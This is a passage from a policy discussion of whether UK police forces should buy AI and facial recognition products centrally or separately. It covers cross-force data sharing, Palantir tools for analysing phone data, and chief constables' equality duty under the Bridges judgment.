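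But a bad choice would also affect every force at once. With 43 separate buyers, a force can at least compare its results with those of a neighbour that uses a different product. The potential harm is growing as forces connect their systems. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that police plan to share far more intelligence across the UK, and that tools under development with Palantir would let investigators use AI to analyse data from mobile phones.

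Chief constables would still have their own equality duty if products were bought centrally. They could rely on a good national test as evidence, since the judges in *Bridges* accepted that a force could satisfy itself through independent verification. Each force would still have to check whether the test matched its own population, cameras and threshold, and would need the right to stop using the product if it did not.
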